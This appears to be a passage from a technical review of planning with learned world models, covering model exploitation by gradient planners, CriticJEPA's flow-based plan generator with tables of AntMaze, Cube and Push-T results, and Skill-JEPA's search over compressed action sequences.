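For example, suppose the true cost of an action is a² but the model predicts (a − 1)². The optimism is then 2a − 1, whose slope is always 2. Starting from a = −3 with η = 0.1, six steps bring the action to about −0.05, where the true cost is almost zero. Further steps move it towards 1, where the predicted cost is 0 but the true cost is 1. Stopping early gives a better action, even though neither cost has a bad local minimum.

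Choosing between finished plans depends only on how the model's errors differ from plan to plan. Let i be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and j the one with the lowest true cost. Since C_pred(i) ≤ C_pred(j),

C_true(i) − C_true(j) ≤ ε(i) − ε(j)

The loss from choosing the wrong plan is therefore no larger than the difference between the model's errors on the two plans. A gradient planner's performance also depends on how quickly the error changes with the action. A small error can have a steep slope, as in the earlier example of a rippled prediction.

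Liu and colleagues compared rankings by executing eight optimised plans, eight recorded plans and eight proposals at 300 saved states. The optimised plans came from eight separate H-JEPA searches. The recorded plans came from similar states in the training data, regardless of the goal the robot was pursuing at the time. A network trained to suggest plans for the current goal produced the proposals.

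| Source of plans | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Best plan chosen | Error of chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random choice would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of optimised plans was no better than chance. Some of this may be unavoidable, since the search has already selected each plan for low predicted cost, which leaves less variation to rank. But average optimism was also about 14 times higher for the optimised plans than for the proposals, so the model made larger errors on them.

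Choosing a good plan requires both useful rankings and candidate plans that lead to the goal. The model ranked recorded plans most accurately, but its choices from them had the highest real error because many of those plans led somewhere other than the current goal. The proposals were aimed at the current goal, and the model's rankings of them were still useful.

### Generating plans and choosing among them

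CriticJEPA uses the trained H-JEPA models unchanged and adds a plan generator at each level. The generator learns from recorded trajectories without rewards. Like GCBC, it treats the state reached by a recorded action sequence as the goal.

The generator is a flow model, which turns random noise into a plan in small steps. If x₀ is noise and x₁ is the recorded plan, training chooses a random point between them,

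x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

and teaches a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from that point, the current state and the goal. To generate a plan, the network starts from new noise and takes four steps in the directions it predicts. Like a diffusion policy, it can therefore propose several different routes.

At each replanning point, CriticJEPA does the following:

1. Generate a batch of plans for the top level, given the current state and the goal.
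2. Optionally improve every plan with a few gradient steps.
3. Roll the plans out through the world model and choose the one with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Pass the first predicted state of that plan to the level below as its subgoal, and repeat the process there.
5. At the bottom level, execute the first part of the chosen plan.

The gradient steps use a cost with an anchor, which penalises movement away from the generated plan:

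J(a) = C(a) + (λ/d)‖a − a_proposed‖²

Here d is the number of entries in the plan and λ is 0.1. The anchor keeps the search closer to familiar actions, but it isn't used in the final choice in step 3. Starting from a network's output resembles a policy warm start, but CriticJEPA does this for the subgoals as well as the actions.

The table compares H-JEPA with three versions of the method. The first executes a single generated plan without checking it. The second chooses from batches of 100 to 200 plans, and the third takes five gradient steps on batches of 25 to 100. Each figure is an average over three trained models, so H-JEPA's AntMaze score is 67.6% here rather than 72%. The last column compares the third version's planning computation with H-JEPA's.

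| Task | H-JEPA | One proposal | Choice only | Choice and five steps | Computation reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, three levels | 67.6% | 44.7% | 78.7% | 89.1% | 26 times |
| FourRoom, three levels | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14 times |
| Cube, two levels | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 44 times |
| Cube, three levels | 48.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 times |
| Push-T, two levels | 43.3% | 34.7% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 79 times |
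| Push-T, three levels | 9.3% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.7% | 13 times |

The smallest gain is on FourRoom, where H-JEPA already succeeded in 96% of trials. Every method still does poorly on three-level Push-T, probably because the world model had too little training data. On two-level Cube, taking gradient steps on a smaller batch did worse than simply choosing from a larger one.

A single proposal, executed without search, is in effect the output of a policy trained by imitation, so its results help compare policies with planners. It solved every Cube and FourRoom task and easily beat gradient planning on Cube. On AntMaze and two-level Push-T, gradient planning did better than the single proposal, and choosing among several proposals did better than both.

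These tests don't show how well the generator would work in unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues created 50 new AntMaze tasks after developing the method, and the version with five gradient steps solved 92.0% of them, compared with 74.7% for H-JEPA. But the new tasks changed only the start and the goal. A new maze would be a harder test, since Sobal and colleagues' policies did worse as the layout became less familiar.

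Most of the improvement on AntMaze came from generating the lowest-level plans. With the model used for the diagnosis and no gradient steps on the proposals, this alone raised success from 72.0% to 84.7%, and generating plans at every level raised it to 86.7%. Generating only the upper-level plans lowered success to 63.3%, so better subgoals alone didn't solve the problem. The upper-level generators mainly saved computation, reducing it by a factor of 70 once the lowest level had a generator.

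A few gradient steps still helped. With that model and a fixed batch size, the success rate was 84.0% without them, 94.7% after two, 91.3% after ten and 90.7% after twenty. The initial improvement is fairly clear. The later decline is consistent with model exploitation, but with 150 trials per setting it could be due to chance.

The experiments don't show how much local minima contributed to H-JEPA's failures. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) lists poor local minima, unfamiliar actions and bad subgoals as causes. It also replaces H-JEPA's gradient steps with generating plans and choosing one at the end, and generated plans can help with all three problems. Jia and colleagues' known-solution test would help separate search failures from scoring failures here too.

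### Searching over skills

The planner can also stay closer to its training data by searching over compressed action sequences instead of raw actions. In AntMaze, random commands to the robot's eight joints usually make it twitch, while the training data shows coordinated walking. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder to compress each group of four actions into a short code, called a skill, and a decoder to turn it back into actions. Both networks also receive the current latent state, so the same skill can produce different joint movements depending on the position of the robot's legs.

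The world model predicts the effect of a skill, and the planner searches over sequences of skills. An extra training term pushes the skills towards a standard normal distribution, which is also the distribution that the planner first samples from. Random samples therefore tend to decode into realistic movements. Couso Coddou and colleagues prove that

error on first samples ≤ error on training skills + B√(D/2)

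where both errors are averages, B is the largest possible error, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two distributions. The bound covers one prediction step and only the planner's first samples.

Skill-JEPA has one world model and sets no subgoals, so it isn't a hierarchy. Planning with skills instead of raw actions raised CEM's success rate on goals 80 steps away from 42% to 62%, averaged over four tasks and three kinds of world model. On AntMaze goals two maze cells away, the rate rose from 0.4% to 38%. Without the extra training term, skills did no better than raw actions on Cube and worse on the other three tasks. Even with the term, skills made little difference on Reacher.

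Refining the search over many rounds could still make the result worse. On Two-Rooms goals 80 steps away, choosing the best of 9,000 random skill sequences succeeded in 94% of trials, while CEM succeeded in 69% when it spread the same number of sequences over 30 rounds. Later rounds may have moved the search away from skills the model predicted well. Couso Coddou and colleagues tested only sampling planners and suggest trying gradient-based ones next. Gradient descent over skills would start from realistic movements, but it might need something like CriticJEPA's anchor to stay near them.
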